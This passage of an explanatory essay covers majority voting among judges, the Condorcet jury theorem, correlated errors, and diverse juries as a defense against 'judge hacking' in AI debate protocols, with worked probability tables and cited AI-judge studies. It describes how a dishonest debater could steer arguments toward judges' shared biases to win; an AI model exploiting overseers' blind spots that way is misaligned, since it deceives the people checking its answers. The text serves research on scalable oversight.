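A panel can correct mistakes that its members make for unrelated reasons. Suppose three arbiters are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently. All three are right 21.6 percent of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With eleven such arbiters, the majority would be right about 75 percent of the time. If the arbiters all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, however many there are.

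This is a small case of the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Later mathematicians relaxed these conditions, as *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) recounts. Some members may be less reliable than others as long as their average accuracy stays above 50 percent, and some versions allow votes to be somewhat correlated.

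Correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding arbiters. Under a common formula, K arbiters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to roughly K ÷ [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent votes, so three arbiters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to one and a half. This helps explain why panels of AI judges often do little or no better than a single good judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models was right 89.61 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 89.55 percent of the time and used a third of the computation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge beat the whole panel.

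### Juries against judge hacking

Shared errors are more dangerous when a persuader can look for them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that an overseer can overcome random noise in human answers by collecting enough of them. Systematic errors need a different remedy, because more people who make the same mistake will only repeat it.

Carro and colleagues report that Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), argue that a judge's errors could let a dishonest debater win, and propose diverse juries as a remedy. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris explains that debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris adds that juries help if their members' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but that combining votes can amplify a bias the jurors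 share.

An example with invented rates shows both effects. Suppose an arbiter correctly judges 90 percent of ordinary claims but only 30 percent of claims that play on one of her biases.

| Claim the debate turns on | One arbiter | Majority of three with the same bias | Majority of three with different biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | 90% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Claim that exploits one bias | 30% | 21.6% | 86.4% |

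If half of all debates depend on each kind of claim, the single arbiter is right 60 percent of the time and the three who share her bias are right 59.4 percent of the time. But a persuader who knows the bias will make every debate depend on it, and accuracy will then fall below these averages. Adding more people who share the bias makes this worse. A majority of eleven would judge a claim that triggers the bias correctly only about 8 percent of the time.

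The diverse jury does far better because two of its members don't have the bias under attack. But if the persuader finds a claim that exploits two members' biases, the majority is right only 46.8 percent of the time. Jurors therefore need to differ in the weaknesses a persuader can find, and differences in age or occupation don't guarantee that.

Carro and colleagues tested parts of the proposal with AI judges. They gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. After a debate, panels of seven judges drawn from five different models discussed the answer, and their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, which could be due to chance. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. Increasing the panels from three judges to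 seven did not reliably improve accuracy.

These results suggest that a panel's diversity matters more than its size, but the members of the diverse panels also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not have come from using different models. The debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for the judges' weaknesses. Nobody has yet tested the jury against the attack it is meant to stop. Among human readers, as described earlier, voting helped modestly and discussion did not help.

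A panel also takes up other people's time, and each member has to read the whole exchange for the vote to be worth much. The bakery owner could ask three people to read the contract and both systems' answers, then each write down a verdict before they talk to each other. Her family would be easiest to recruit, but if they all want her out of the contract, their three votes may be worth little more than one. Another shopkeeper who hasn't heard which answer she is hoping for might add more, even if he knows no more about contracts.
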